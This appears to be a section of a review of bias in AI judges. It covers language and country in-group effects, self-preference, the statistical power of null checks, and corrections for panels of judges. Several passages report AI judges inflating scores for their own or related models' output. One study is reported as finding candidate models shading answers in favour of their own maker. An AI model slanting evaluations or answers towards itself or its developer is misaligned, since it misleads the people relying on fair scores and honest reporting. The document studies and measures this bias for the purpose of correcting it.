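A judge can sometimes identify a text's author even when the name is removed. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026), Qwen 2.5 72B identified the human author of an anonymised scientific paper 42% of the time, compared with 11% for people. A judge can also favour a model from its own family without recognising it, because it prefers that model's style or makes the same mistakes. Most of the evidence for same-family preference comes from judges that saw no authors' names, so hiding names alone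 is unlikely to remove the preference.

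## Language and country of origin

A judge and a candidate from unrelated companies may still share a main training language or a country of origin. A judge that scores an answer higher in Chinese than in English may only be showing a leniency towards Chinese that all judges share. This is an in-group effect if judges trained mainly on Chinese show more of that leniency than judges trained mainly on English. Similarly, favouritism by country would mean that judges from Chinese companies score Chinese companies' models higher than judges from American companies do. As with compatriot bias in sport, these effects can be detected only when judges of different origins grade the same answers, which few studies have had them do.

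### The same answer in different languages

*Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) compared scores for the same content in 23 languages, using professional translations of an English test set. Languages with less text on the web tended to score higher. On a scale from 1 to 5, four judges gave the Hindi versions an average of 3.71, the English versions 3.25 and the Italian versions 3.20. Four reward models, which developers train to output a single number for quality, also favoured languages with less web text (a rank correlation of −0.81 between score and amount of text). GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen3-32B showed the same pattern, and English was among the three lowest-scoring languages for each.

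These shifts matter when the same pass mark applies to every language. One reward model accepted 23% of safety answers in English and 67% in Ukrainian, although in both languages it was good at picking the better of two answers.

*Fairness or Fluency?* cites earlier studies that found the opposite, with judges giving lower scores to languages with little training text. The results may conflict because Zhou and colleagues scored only the worse answer from each pair. A judge that reads Hindi poorly could score bad answers too high because it misses their faults, and good answers too low because it misses their merits.

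Zhou and colleagues propose that judges give higher scores when they are uncertain. The reward models gave higher scores to languages whose text was harder for their underlying models to predict. Within a single language, however, chat answers that were harder to predict tended to get lower scores. A judge can therefore score familiar text higher within each language and still give higher scores to unfamiliar languages.

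Results differ again when judges compare answers written in different languages. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, seven judges chose between a correct and an incorrect answer, one in English and the other in one of 14 languages. Although instructed to ignore language, most favoured the English answer when the question was in English. When the question was in the other language, Aya Expanse 32B still nearly always favoured English, while M-Prometheus 14B nearly always favoured the other language.

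In *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, Yin (2026) had judges compare the same correct answer in English and Chinese, with ties allowed. Four judges called a tie in 82.3% to 97.5% of cases, and when they picked a winner, all four chose Chinese more often. A general preference for English over Chinese is therefore unlikely, at least when the content is the same.

### A judge's main training language

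Both Zhou and colleagues and Yin used judges of different origins, so their published averages allow a rough test for an in-group effect. The test takes each judge's lean towards Chinese over English and subtracts the average lean of the judges probably trained on less Chinese. A positive difference would suggest that judges favour their main training language.

| Judge with probably more Chinese training | Its lean towards Chinese | Comparison judges | Their average lean | Difference |
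|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B (points out of 5) | +0.17 | Llama 3.1 70B | +0.18 | −0.01 |
| Reward model built on Qwen 2 7B (standardised score) | −0.36 | Three reward models built on Llama or Gemma | +0.33 | −0.69 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (percentage points) | +1.1 | GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash | +5.5 | −4.4 |

None of the differences is positive. The last difference depends heavily on Claude Haiku 4.5, which picked the Chinese version in 15.0% of cases and the English one in 2.6%. Without Claude, that difference is −1.0. GPT-4.1 mini also wrote the Chinese translations in Yin's study, so its preference for Chinese may partly be a preference for its own output.

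This is only weak evidence against a language in-group effect. Each row has only one judge on the Chinese side, and Qwen and DeepSeek may have been trained on more English than Chinese text. The reward models' developers also used different preference data, which could affect the scores more than the underlying models do.

In Yin's main test, the judges had to identify which of two answers followed an instruction. When the whole comparison was in Chinese instead of English, DeepSeek's accuracy fell by 2.7 points, while the American judges lost between 4.1 and 6.0 points. DeepSeek may read Chinese better than they do, which is different from favouring it, but it was also the most accurate judge in English.

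### Translation tests that a model writes and grades itself

Language can also change how strongly a judge favours its own work. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) studied tests in which one model writes the source texts and grades the translations. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 translated into English from Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo, languages with relatively little training text. The tests used 200 texts per language.

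The researchers isolated the effect of writing the test by having a separate translation metric score the results, and the effect of grading by using texts written by people. For each role, the table shows how many places higher, out of three, each model ranked when it held that role than when the other two did.

| Model's role | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the test | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
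| Graded the translations | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Did both | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.55 |

When a model both wrote the test and did the grading, it ranked itself first on average. Xu and colleagues conclude that the two biases compound, because doing both gave every model a larger advantage than writing the test alone. But for Gemini and GPT-4.1, doing both gave a smaller advantage than grading alone, and only Claude's advantage from doing both exceeded the sum of its two separate advantages. These comparisons are rough because the grading-only condition used different texts. All the figures may also be somewhat too high, because a model that moves itself up a ranking pushes the others down.

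Writing the test helped partly because the models wrote repetitively in these languages. In 22.3% of Gemini's texts, a four-word sequence occurred at least ten times. Gemini was better than the other models at turning its own repetitive texts into normal English. When the researchers kept only the 50 most varied of every 200 texts, the advantage from writing the test shrank for all three models and disappeared for Claude.

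The grading bias also appeared with texts written by people, so repetitive writing can't explain it. It was 0.30 to 0.44 places for translations into English, but there was no consistent bias for translations from English into Bemba or Aymara. Shared errors are one possible explanation, since a model probably misreads Bemba more often than English.

Xu and colleagues report much less self-preference in widely used languages, but part of this is a ceiling effect. In Chinese-to-English translation, Gemini gave all three models between 5.998 and 6.000 out of 6, which left no room to favour any of them. In a separate test with open-ended questions, GPT-4.1's advantage from grading its own answers was about 0.2 places in English, Korean and Bemba, while Gemini's rose from almost nothing in English to 0.39 in Bemba.

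All three models come from American companies, so the study cannot show whether judges favour a language or a country. It does suggest that the strength of self-preference in English may not reliably predict its strength in other languages.

### Whose ratings judges resemble

*Jury Duty* compared three American judges (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Llama 4 Scout) with three Chinese ones (GLM-5, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen 3 VL Flash). The judges rated 626 images of food, fashion and architecture, half showing American subjects and half Chinese ones. Each image came with an opinion question, which they answered on a scale from 1 to 5. Five American and five mainland Chinese raters answered the same questions.

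For each rating, the researchers calculated

tilt = distance from the American raters − distance from the Chinese raters

A positive tilt means the judge was closer to the Chinese raters, and the average tilt across the judges was +0.339 points. The average was positive largely because the judges rarely gave a 1 or 2, and the Chinese raters gave the higher scores to many of the images on which the two groups disagreed.

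After controlling for the image and the prompt, American judges had a tilt 0.096 points lower than Chinese judges, meaning their ratings were slightly closer to those of American raters. Differences between images accounted for 57% of the variation in tilt, and the judge's origin added very little. Telling a judge to answer as an American or a Chinese person had an effect of about 0.5 points. When the researchers measured similarity by correlation instead of distance, the effect of origin was no longer distinguishable from zero (*p* = 0.52).

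The reported *p*-value for the 0.096-point result is tiny, but it is based on a sample of images, not of judges. Six judges can be divided into an "American" three and a "Chinese" three in only 20 ways, so a two-sided permutation test on the judges could not give a *p*-value below 2/20, or 0.10, even if the real division gave the most extreme result. The finding is therefore better evidence about these six models than about American and Chinese models in general.

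None of this shows which models the judges favour, because Gemini 3 Pro Image made all the images. Shared national taste could lead to favouritism only if a country's models also produced work that suited that taste, and they may not. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) gave two surveys of moral and social values to ten Chinese and ten American models. All 20 answered more like Americans than like Chinese people, and asking in Chinese changed this only slightly.

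### Labels that name a country

Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether a model's rating of a statement changes with the stated nationality of its author. Four models (o3-mini, Grok 2, the French model Mistral and the Chinese model DeepSeek Reasoner) wrote 4,800 statements on 24 social and political topics. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement, from 0 to 100%, under ten conditions. In some conditions, the prompt attributed the statement to a person from China, the United States or France.

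The label "a person from China" lowered all four judges' agreement with the statements they rated. DeepSeek's agreement fell most, by 6.18 points compared with its ratings without a label. For statements on international relations, it fell by 24.43 points, compared with 14.22 for Grok 2 and 2.64 for o3-mini. This is the reverse of in-group favouritism, though it probably doesn't reflect hostility to Chinese authors. DeepSeek's agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence was 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China". The reason given in its output was that a Chinese person would be expected to hold the official view. Grok 2's agreement with a statement supporting public healthcare similarly fell from 95% to 0% when the author was described as American.

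The judges were therefore partly rating whether an opinion suited its supposed author. The labels also described people, not AI models, and agreeing with an opinion is different from judging the quality of an answer.

### American and Chinese judges on the same answers

Some researchers have had both American and Chinese AI judges grade the same models to check whether their results depend on the judge's origin. For *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o mini and a Chinese model each classified the stance of 1,505 answers about tensions between the US and China. They gave the same label 97.9% of the time, and the average difference was 0.027 points on the stance scale. In *Poli-Bias* (2026), Claude and the Chinese model GLM-4.7 scored how consistently other models treated different countries and ranked those models similarly.

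This agreement is reassuring for those studies, but it doesn't rule out favouritism. The average difference could be near zero even if a Chinese judge graded Chinese models slightly more leniently and American ones slightly more strictly. The judges were also identifying stances and inconsistencies, which leaves less room for preference than grading quality does.

In Germani and Spitale's unlabelled ratings, models from three countries rated their own and each other's texts. DeepSeek was the only Chinese model, so favouritism towards Chinese models can't be separated from favouritism towards itself. On Taiwan, DeepSeek's agreement was 91.7% with its own texts, 86.6% with Mistral's, 82.9% with o3-mini's and 56.3% with Grok 2's. The other American model, o3-mini, scored much higher than Grok 2, so Grok 2's low figure probably comes from the content of its texts, which included support for Taiwan's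 independence.

Awuni and colleagues came closer to a proper test by using a panel with two American families (Llama and Gemma) and two Chinese ones (Qwen and Yi). A test for favouritism by country would exclude each judge's verdicts on its own family. It would compare Qwen's support for Yi with the support Yi gets from Llama and Gemma, then do the same for the other three families. Awuni and colleagues did not report this comparison.

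Han and Kim's comparison with human votes shows what looks like favouritism by country. All five judges were American models, and all five gave Alibaba's and Mistral's systems fewer wins than voters did. But no Chinese or French model judged the same battles, so it is equally possible that judges from every country score those systems' style lower.

### A direct test

A single experiment could measure both in-group effects. American and Chinese models would each answer the same requests in English and Chinese, and professional translators would produce the other version of every answer. Judges from both countries would then score all the versions without seeing who wrote them:

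score = version effect + judge effect + θ × (judge's main language) + κ × (same country) + λ × (same family) + error

Each answer has a separate version effect in each language, which absorbs the answer's quality, any change in quality from translation, and any leniency that all the judges show towards that language. "Judge's main language" equals 1 when the answer is in the language that dominated the judge's training, so θ measures favouritism by language. Similarly, κ measures favouritism by country. Including λ keeps same-family preference and self-preference from inflating κ.

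Suppose judges trained mainly on Chinese give the Chinese versions an average of 7.4 and the English versions 7.0, while judges trained mainly on English give them 7.3 and 7.1. Both groups score the Chinese versions higher, by 0.4 and 0.2 points respectively. The interaction is the difference between those gaps, 0.2 points. θ is half of that, because each group scores its own language 0.1 points higher than the other group does.

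The answers would need to be half good and half bad, since a judge that reads Chinese well will mark bad Chinese answers lower than other judges do. Each country would also need at least two companies, or "same country" would be the same as "same family". The number of judges matters more than the number of answers. With four judges from each country instead of three, there are 70 possible divisions, and the smallest possible *p*-value falls from 0.10 to 2/70, or about 0.03.

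## Checks for favouritism inside published evaluations

Researchers who build a benchmark around AI judges sometimes check whether those judges favour related models, usually in an appendix. Most of these checks find little or no favouritism, which seems to conflict with the results from the crossed panels and the training experiments. Whether the results conflict depends on how small an effect each check could have detected.

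### One judge from the winning family

Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, tested how 24 models behave under pressure, for example when a user with a failing business plan insists on praise for it. Claude Opus 4.5 scored the conversations from 1 to 5, and Claude models, including Opus 4.5 itself, took the top two places. To check for favouritism, the researchers had OpenAI and Google models score about 450 of the same conversations.

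| Judge | Mean score | Standard deviation | Extra points for Claude models | The same gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.06 | 1.39 | 0.34 | 0.245 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.43 | 1.54 | 0.39 | 0.253 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4.15 | 1.60 | 0.35 | 0.219 |

The Claude judge gave Claude models a 0.34-point advantage, but the unrelated judges gave them about the same, so the gap alone does not show favouritism. The Claude judge's gap is 0.03 points smaller than the average of the other two, but 0.01 standard deviations larger when each judge's spread of scores is taken into account. Petrova and Burden report a remaining bias of 0.01 points and call it negligible.

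They give no margin of error, but their figures allow a rough one. The judges' spreads and correlations imply that the gap between the Claude judge's score and the average of the other two has a standard deviation of about 0.9 points from one conversation to the next. If half of the 450 conversations came from Claude models, the standard error of the remaining bias would be

0.9 × √(1/225 + 1/225) ≈ 0.085

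The 95% interval would then run from about −0.16 to +0.18 points, and any other split would make it wider. On the leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.5 beat GPT-5.2 by 0.12 points, while the three Claude models averaged about 0.9 points more than the other 21 models. Favouritism is therefore unlikely to explain most of the Claude models' lead over the field, but it could have put Claude Opus 4.5 ahead of GPT-5.2.

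The conversations in the check were also unusual, since Claude's advantage in them was only about a third of its advantage on the full leaderboard. Human raters' scores for 50 conversations had a correlation of 0.84 with the Claude judge's. This suggests that the judge is generally reliable, but a small bonus for every Claude answer would barely lower a correlation calculated across all the models.

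### How many answers a check needs

Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. To measure a lift separately from leniency, they need answers from the judge's relatives and answers from unrelated models. With equal numbers of both, the requirement is

answers in each group = 2 × (2.8 × σ / lift)²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the gap between the related judge's score and the other judges' average. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84, for 80% power. With σ at 0.9 points, as estimated above, the formula gives these numbers:

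| Lift to detect, on a scale from 1 to 5 | Answers from relatives | Answers from unrelated models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 141 | 141 |
| 0.20 | 318 | 318 |
| 0.10 | 1,270 | 1,270 |
| 0.05 | 5,080 | 5,080 |

Halving the lift quadruples the number of answers needed to detect it. With 225 answers in each group, the check on Claude Opus 4.5 could reliably detect a lift of about 0.24 points. The medical rubric scores from Pombal and colleagues contained a lift of about 0.9 points out of 100, or 0.036 on a scale from 1 to 5. Detecting a lift that small would take nearly 10,000 answers in each group.

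The formula also assumes that the answers are independent. If many of them respond to the same few prompts, the real requirement is higher.

A result that is not statistically significant can therefore mean that the effect is tiny or that the study was too small. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand, 2026) illustrates the difference. In its experiment, two kinds of AI team wrote reports on 43 laptops. One kind had a manager model that could order the others to revise their work, while the manager in the other kind could only comment. Five judges scored the two sets of reports almost equally for structure, with a difference of 0.09 standard deviations (*p* = 0.56).

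The researchers then ran an equivalence test to check whether the data ruled out an effect larger than a chosen size. The data ruled out a difference of more than 0.35 standard deviations (*p* = 0.048), but not one of more than 0.20 (*p* = 0.24). A confidence interval gives similar information, so a null result without one is hard to interpret.

### Removing a judge from the panel

When a benchmark uses several judges, its authors can recompute the results without the one related to a candidate. Suppose a panel has *J* judges. The related judge gives the candidate an average score of *r*, and the others give it an average of *m*. The candidate's mean is then

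(*r* + (*J* − 1)*m*) / *J*

Without the related judge it is *m*, so the removal lowers the candidate's mean by (*r* − *m*) / *J*.

Awuni and colleagues found an average lift of 0.067. A lift of that size from one judge would raise the mean by about 0.022 in a panel of three and 0.013 in a panel of five, so even a biased judge should change a panel's mean only slightly. On a leaderboard with a single judge, the score rises by the full lift.

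When one of *J* judges is removed, multiplying the change in a candidate's mean score by *J* gives the gap between that judge's score and the mean of the others. Part of that gap may be leniency towards all candidates. Suppose that removing one of three judges lowers its relative's mean by 0.10 points and unrelated candidates' means by an average of 0.06. The judge is lenient towards everyone, and the extra lift it gives its relative is 3 × (0.10 − 0.06) = 0.12 points.

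Leniency does not affect ranks, because removing a lenient judge lowers every candidate's score equally. But ranks also obscure most of the lift. A check in *AlienBench* (Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen, 2026) illustrates this. Ten models each wrote 180 descriptions of alien creatures. Three judges marked ten features of each creature, such as how it moves, as typical of Earth animals or not, giving a score from 0 to 10. Four of the models had a related judge on the panel, and the researchers expected a favoured model to drop in rank when its related judge was removed.

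| Candidate | Judge removed | Score with all judges | Rank before, after | Lift needed to lose a place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.14 | 5, 4 | 0.51 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.72 | 8, 8 | 1.08 |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.4 | 4.36 | 9, 9 | 3.24 more than Luna's |
| GPT-6 Luna | GPT-5.4 | 3.28 | 10, 10 | Already last |

The last column is three times the gap to the candidate below. None of the four lost a place, but Luna was already last, so it could not have. Astra could only have fallen below Luna, and removing GPT-5.4 would have removed any boost they shared from both. The check was therefore informative only about Claude and Gemini, and Gemini's judge could have given it an extra point out of 10 without changing its rank. Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen acknowledge that their check can miss differences too small to affect ranks.

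Claude's result is better evidence against favouritism than an unchanged rank would be. According to the paper's main text, all four candidates kept their ranks, but according to its appendix, Claude Opus 5.5 rose from fifth to fourth without the Claude judge. It overtook Qwen3.8 27B, which had been 0.09 points ahead with all three judges. For the order to reverse, the Claude judge must have scored Qwen at least 3 × 0.09 = 0.27 points higher than Claude Opus 5.5, while the other two judges together slightly preferred Claude.

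The judges' scores would allow a finer test than the ranks. The panel's agreement (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.913) and the spread of scores suggest that one judge typically differed from the average of the other two by about 1 point on a single description. With 180 descriptions per candidate, comparing scores could detect favouritism that raised a candidate's average score by about 0.2 points.

Removing judges can also test a conclusion unrelated to model families. Agachan and colleagues removed each of their five judges in turn. Teams without a commanding manager scored significantly higher for usefulness every time, but their advantage in clarity was no longer significant when Qwen, GLM or Gemini was removed. The judges had also written some of the reports, but favouritism should largely cancel out because both reports on each laptop came from the same models in the same roles.

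Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, tried to limit self-preference instead of measuring it. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were both judges and candidates, and each answer received the lower of their two scores, so one judge's inflated score could not raise the result above the other judge's score.

Taking the lower of the two judges' verdicts protects against bias mainly when the answer is poor. Suppose each judge passes or fails an answer independently, the unrelated judge passes it with probability *q*, and bias raises the related judge's chance of passing it by *b*. Bias then raises the expected score by *b*/2 if the verdicts are averaged, and by *b* × *q* if the lower one is used. For an answer that the unrelated judge would pass 80% of the time, the increase is 0.8*b* with the lower verdict and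 only 0.5*b* with the average.

### Small effects in both directions

Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth (2026) reported the lift directly in *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning*. They trained small Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models to comment on stories, then had larger models from the same families judge the comments in pairs. Each figure below is the win rate one judge gave a family minus the average win rate the other two judges gave that family, in percentage points.

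| Judge | Gemma's comments | Llama's comments | Qwen's comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | **+3.80** | −5.07 | +1.26 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −4.15 | **+2.63** | +1.52 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | +0.35 | +2.43 | **−2.78** |

The same-family figures, in bold, average +1.2 points. Awuni and colleagues found an average of 6.7 points with these three families and Yi, and their Qwen judge favoured its own family by 7.6 points instead of marking it down. The difference may be partly due to training. Half of the Gemma, Llama and Qwen systems that Stahl and colleagues compared had been further trained for the same qualities, which may have made the families write more alike.

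The researchers describe the biases as small and do not give confidence intervals. If the judges compared all 14 systems on all 600 test stories, they compared 54,600 pairs, so the figures probably reflect real differences between these judges. It is less clear whether those differences are related to family, because the largest figures in the table are for unrelated families.

Three judges can be matched with three families in six ways. The true matching gives an average of +1.2 points, but two of the five false ones give more (+2.6 and +1.4), so any favouritism the judges showed towards their own families was indistinguishable from chance. Even if the true matching had ranked first, that would happen by chance one time in six, so three families are too few for this comparison to show an effect.

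### A precise answer to a different question

In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) asked 21 models from seven companies about 206 news stories, each reflecting badly on one of those companies. AI judges scored how favourable each answer was. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI tended to go easier on their own company than other models did.

The researchers then tested whether the judges were biased too. Their regression resembled the ones for sports judges, with fixed effects for the candidate, the story, the judge and the wording of the question. Another term measured whether judges gave answers higher scores when the story was about the judge's own company. For the permutation test, the researchers fitted the regression without that term, shuffled the unexplained part of the scores 100,000 times and re-estimated the term each time.

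The estimates ranged from −0.5% of the scoring range for Anthropic's judges to +1.6% for Alibaba's. All seven 95% intervals included zero, and the smallest *p*-value was 0.18. The intervals were narrow, with upper limits of 2.2% or less for five companies, 3.8% for Alibaba and 4.5% for DeepSeek. The same data were good enough to detect the candidates' loyalty to their own companies, which was 3.6% for OpenAI's models and 14.8% for xAI's. For most of the companies, this is good evidence that the judges had little or no such bias.

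However, the test concerns the company in the story, not the company that made the candidate. Finke and Casper suggest that the judges showed no bias because they were not told which model had written an answer. That would explain a lack of favouritism towards related models, but not a lack of bias about the company in the story, which the judges did know.

A judge that favoured models from its own family on every subject would affect this test only indirectly, because half of each candidate's answers were about its own maker. The researchers could test for same-family preference directly by replacing the story's company with the candidate's maker in the regression.

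### Which null results are informative

| Study | Result | Effect it could have missed | Evidence on same-family preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finke and Casper | −0.5% to +1.6% of the scoring range | Up to 1.3–4.5%, depending on the company | Precise, but mostly about another kind of bias |
| Petrova and Burden | 0.01 points on a scale from 1 to 5 | Up to about 0.18 points, or more with an uneven split | Makes a large lift for Claude unlikely, but not a small one |
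| Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen | No candidate lost a place | 0.5 points out of 10 for Claude, over 1 for Gemini | Weak, apart from Claude's rise |
| Stahl and colleagues | +3.8, +2.6 and −2.8 percentage points | Unknown, without intervals | Mixed, with too few families to generalise |

### Why these checks find less favouritism

Petrova and Burden's null result and the crossed panel's positive one are easier to reconcile than they first appear, partly because small preferences have more visible effects in pairwise comparisons than in absolute scores. Suppose two models are equally good on average, and the gaps a judge sees between their answers follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If the judge adds 0.25 points to one model's answers, that model's win rate rises from 50% to 56.6%. That increase is almost as large as the one Awuni and colleagues found, but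 0.25 points is close to the smallest lift that Petrova and Burden could reliably detect.

Absolute scores also have a ceiling. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 4.66 out of 5 on that leaderboard, and a judge cannot raise a score that is already 5. In a pairwise comparison, the same judge could still prefer one excellent answer to another.

Detailed rubrics probably also help, because they leave less to a judge's taste. The alien-creature judges agreed almost perfectly about how a creature moves (alpha of 0.944), where the rule is simple, but much less about its sense organs (0.422). If shared taste causes favouritism, the lift should be larger for sense organs. But a rubric does not guarantee fairness. In the study by Pombal and colleagues, judges tended to wrongly pass more answers from their own family even when a program could check every requirement.

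Stronger judges are a less convincing explanation. Petrova and Burden, like Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen, used much newer judges than Awuni and colleagues. But the judges in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* were newer still, and they ranked their own family's medical answers more than one place higher than outside judges did. Stahl and colleagues found mixed effects with judges from 2024.

Selection may also make the judges in published benchmarks less biased than AI judges in general, because researchers who find that a judge strongly favours related models can replace it before publishing.

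## How a panel can correct for related judges

The simplest remedy for favouritism is to discard every score that a judge gives to a related candidate. This removes the extra credit, but it leaves each candidate with a different panel, and some panels are more lenient than others.

### Leaving out related judges

Suppose candidates A, B and C each deserve a 7, and each has a related judge. Judge A scores everyone 1 point too high, judge B is accurate and judge C scores everyone 1 point too low. None of the judges favours one candidate over another.

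| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Mean of all three | Mean without its own judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 8 | 7 | 6 | 7.0 | 6.5 |
| Candidate B | 8 | 7 | 6 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Candidate C | 8 | 7 | 6 | 7.0 | 7.5 |

Leaving out each candidate's own judge creates a ranking among candidates that should tie. Candidate C comes first because its score excludes the strict judge, and candidate A comes last because its score excludes the lenient one.

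The repair is to estimate the candidates' quality and the judges' leniency together, using only the six scores that remain:

score = candidate's quality + judge's leniency + error

Judge A gave B and C the same score, and judge B gave A and C the same score, so all three must be equally good. The fit therefore gives each of them a 7.

The trap also appears in real data. The average scores that Zhu and colleagues published for five models grading one another give these results:

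| Candidate | Mean of all five judges | Mean without its own judge | Joint fit without its own judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.75 | 8.47 | 8.68 |
| GPT-5.2 | 8.72 | 8.73 | 8.56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.61 | 8.64 | 8.55 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.86 | 7.65 | 7.82 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.13 | 6.91 | 6.79 |

Gemini was the most lenient of the five judges and GPT-5.2 the strictest. Without its own judge's score, Gemini falls from first place to third, and the joint fit puts it back in first. The fit is approximate here, because it assumes that a judge is equally lenient to every candidate, and Qwen gave them all about 8.

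Some benchmarks already use a joint fit. Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026), in *GIM*, tested 53 model configurations on 820 problems with five judges. After converting each score to a logarithmic scale, they fitted

score = *a* × (θ − *b*) + γ + error

where θ is the candidate's ability, *b* is the problem's difficulty, *a* is how sharply the problem separates strong candidates from weak ones, and γ is the judge's leniency. Missing scores simply drop out of the calculation. The judges' raw leniency differed by up to 8.2 percentage points, but after the adjustment, any one judge placed a model within three places of its rank under the full panel. For ratings in steps, such as 1 to 5, *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) uses a many-facet Rasch model, in which the judge's strictness lowers the odds of each higher rating.

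Neither model corrects favouritism by itself, because each assigns a judge one level of leniency for all candidates. The analyst must still leave out the related scores or add a same-family term. Leaving them out works only if the remaining scores overlap enough. With only two families, each judge would grade only the other family, and no fit could separate the judges' leniency from the candidates' quality.

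A neutral judge, one unrelated to any candidate, can grade every candidate without favouring a relative. *K-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on scientific requests, had three judges, two of which were also candidates. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked GPT-5.6 Luna, from the same model family, second of nine, while both other judges ranked Luna fourth. Where the full panel and the neutral judge disagree, *K-Bench* gives priority to the neutral judge's order, although the result then depends on one judge's preferences.

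### Balancing the panel

A panel can also keep the related judges but give every candidate the same mixture of judges. Zhu and colleagues propose rotating the judges, so that the first grades one answer, the second grades the next, and so on. Each judge then grades every candidate equally often, so leniency cancels out, and grading an answer costs the same as with one judge.

A test with five verdicts per question measured how often each method ranked a different model first than the full panel did. This happened in 51% of trials with a single randomly chosen judge, 33% with a new random judge for each answer, 27% when all five judges graded the same answer, and 20% with rotation. Rotation did better than using all five judges on one answer because it covered five answers with the same number of verdicts. These figures measure agreement with the panel, which could itself be wrong.

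Rotation only dilutes favouritism. If one of five judges gives a related model an extra 0.5 points, that model's average rises by 0.1. The ranking is unaffected if every candidate has one related judge and all the increases are equal, but a candidate with no related judge falls 0.1 points behind the others.

In-group favouritism has a larger effect when a panel includes several judges from one family. Suppose two of the five judges come from family A and the other three from families B, C and D. If each judge scores its own family's candidates 0.5 points too high, the panel's average rises by 0.2 points for A's candidates and by 0.1 for those of B, C and D. Averaging the two A judges first, so that each family gets one vote, makes the gain 0.125 points for all four families, but candidates from a fifth family still gain nothing.

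Favouritism is also unlikely to raise every model's score equally. *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026) had 11 models that read images and text grade one another's conversations. After adjusting for each judge's leniency and each model's quality, it found that every model favoured itself, by an average of 2.6 points out of 100. The weakest model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, favoured itself by 12.9 points. Averaging scores over all 11 judges would reduce Qwen's advantage to about 1.2 points and a typical model's to about 0.2.

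### Subtracting an estimated lift

A more precise correction is to estimate the lift and subtract it. If one of *J* judges is related to the candidate:

corrected score = panel score − lift / *J*

standard error = √(SE(panel score)² + (SE(lift) / *J*)²)

The second line carries the uncertainty about the lift into the final score. It assumes that the lift comes from separate data.

Suppose a candidate scores 7.40 and an unrelated rival scores 7.25, each with a standard error of 0.10. The estimated lift from a related judge is 0.30, with a standard error of 0.15. If that judge is one of three on the panel, the candidate's corrected score is 7.30 with a standard error of 0.11, so it keeps a small lead. If the related judge were the only judge, the corrected score would be 7.10 with a standard error of 0.18. The candidate would then trail by 0.15 points, with a standard error of about 0.21, so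 the result would be a tie.

If the analyst estimates a candidate's lift from the same scores that need correcting, and leniency plays no part, subtracting the lift gives exactly the mean of the other judges' scores, which is the same result as excluding the related judge. Subtraction has an advantage over exclusion only when the analyst estimates the lift from other prompts or candidates, because the related judge can then still help to distinguish good answers from bad ones.

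Correcting a judge's scores with an estimate of favouritism measured on other judges is risky because judges differ so much. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* found that the effect of grading one's own work had a standard deviation between judges of 0.41 to 0.63 points on a 7-point scale. If the effect is normally distributed, an untested judge's self-preference could easily be 0.8 points or more above or below the average. Subtracting the average from every judge's scores would therefore overcorrect some and undercorrect others. It would also remove any extra credit that a related model deserved.

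### Medians and trimmed means

A panel can also limit the influence of extreme scores by using the median, which is the middle score, or a trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest scores before averaging. For yes-or-no verdicts, the median is the majority vote.

Suppose that, without favouritism, five judges would score an answer 6.6, 6.8, 7.0, 7.2 and 7.4. The mean, median and trimmed mean are all 7.0. The table shows what happens when one judge adds extra credit.

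| Judge that adds credit | Its new score | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The most generous adds 1 point | 8.4 | 7.2 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| The strictest adds 1 point | 7.6 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| The strictest adds 3 points | 9.6 | 7.6 | 7.2 | 7.2 |

Trimming removes the whole effect in the first case and none of it in the second. In the second case, it drops the inflated score, but that score has already pushed another judge's 7.4 into the average and a 6.8 out of it. Trimming therefore protects well against a judge that grossly inflates its relative's scores, but less well against the lifts found in most studies, which are small compared with ordinary disagreement between judges. Trimming also works better if each judge's leniency is subtracted first. Otherwise the panel will keep dropping its most lenient and strictest judges, whether or not they are biased.

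In sport, trimming might also change how judges score. The compatriot bonus that Krumer and colleagues found in freeski halfpipe shrank after the sport began trimming. They measured the bonus in the judges' individual scores, which trimming does not alter. Published results show which scores the panel dropped, so judges who care about their reputations may try to keep their scores within the range that counts.

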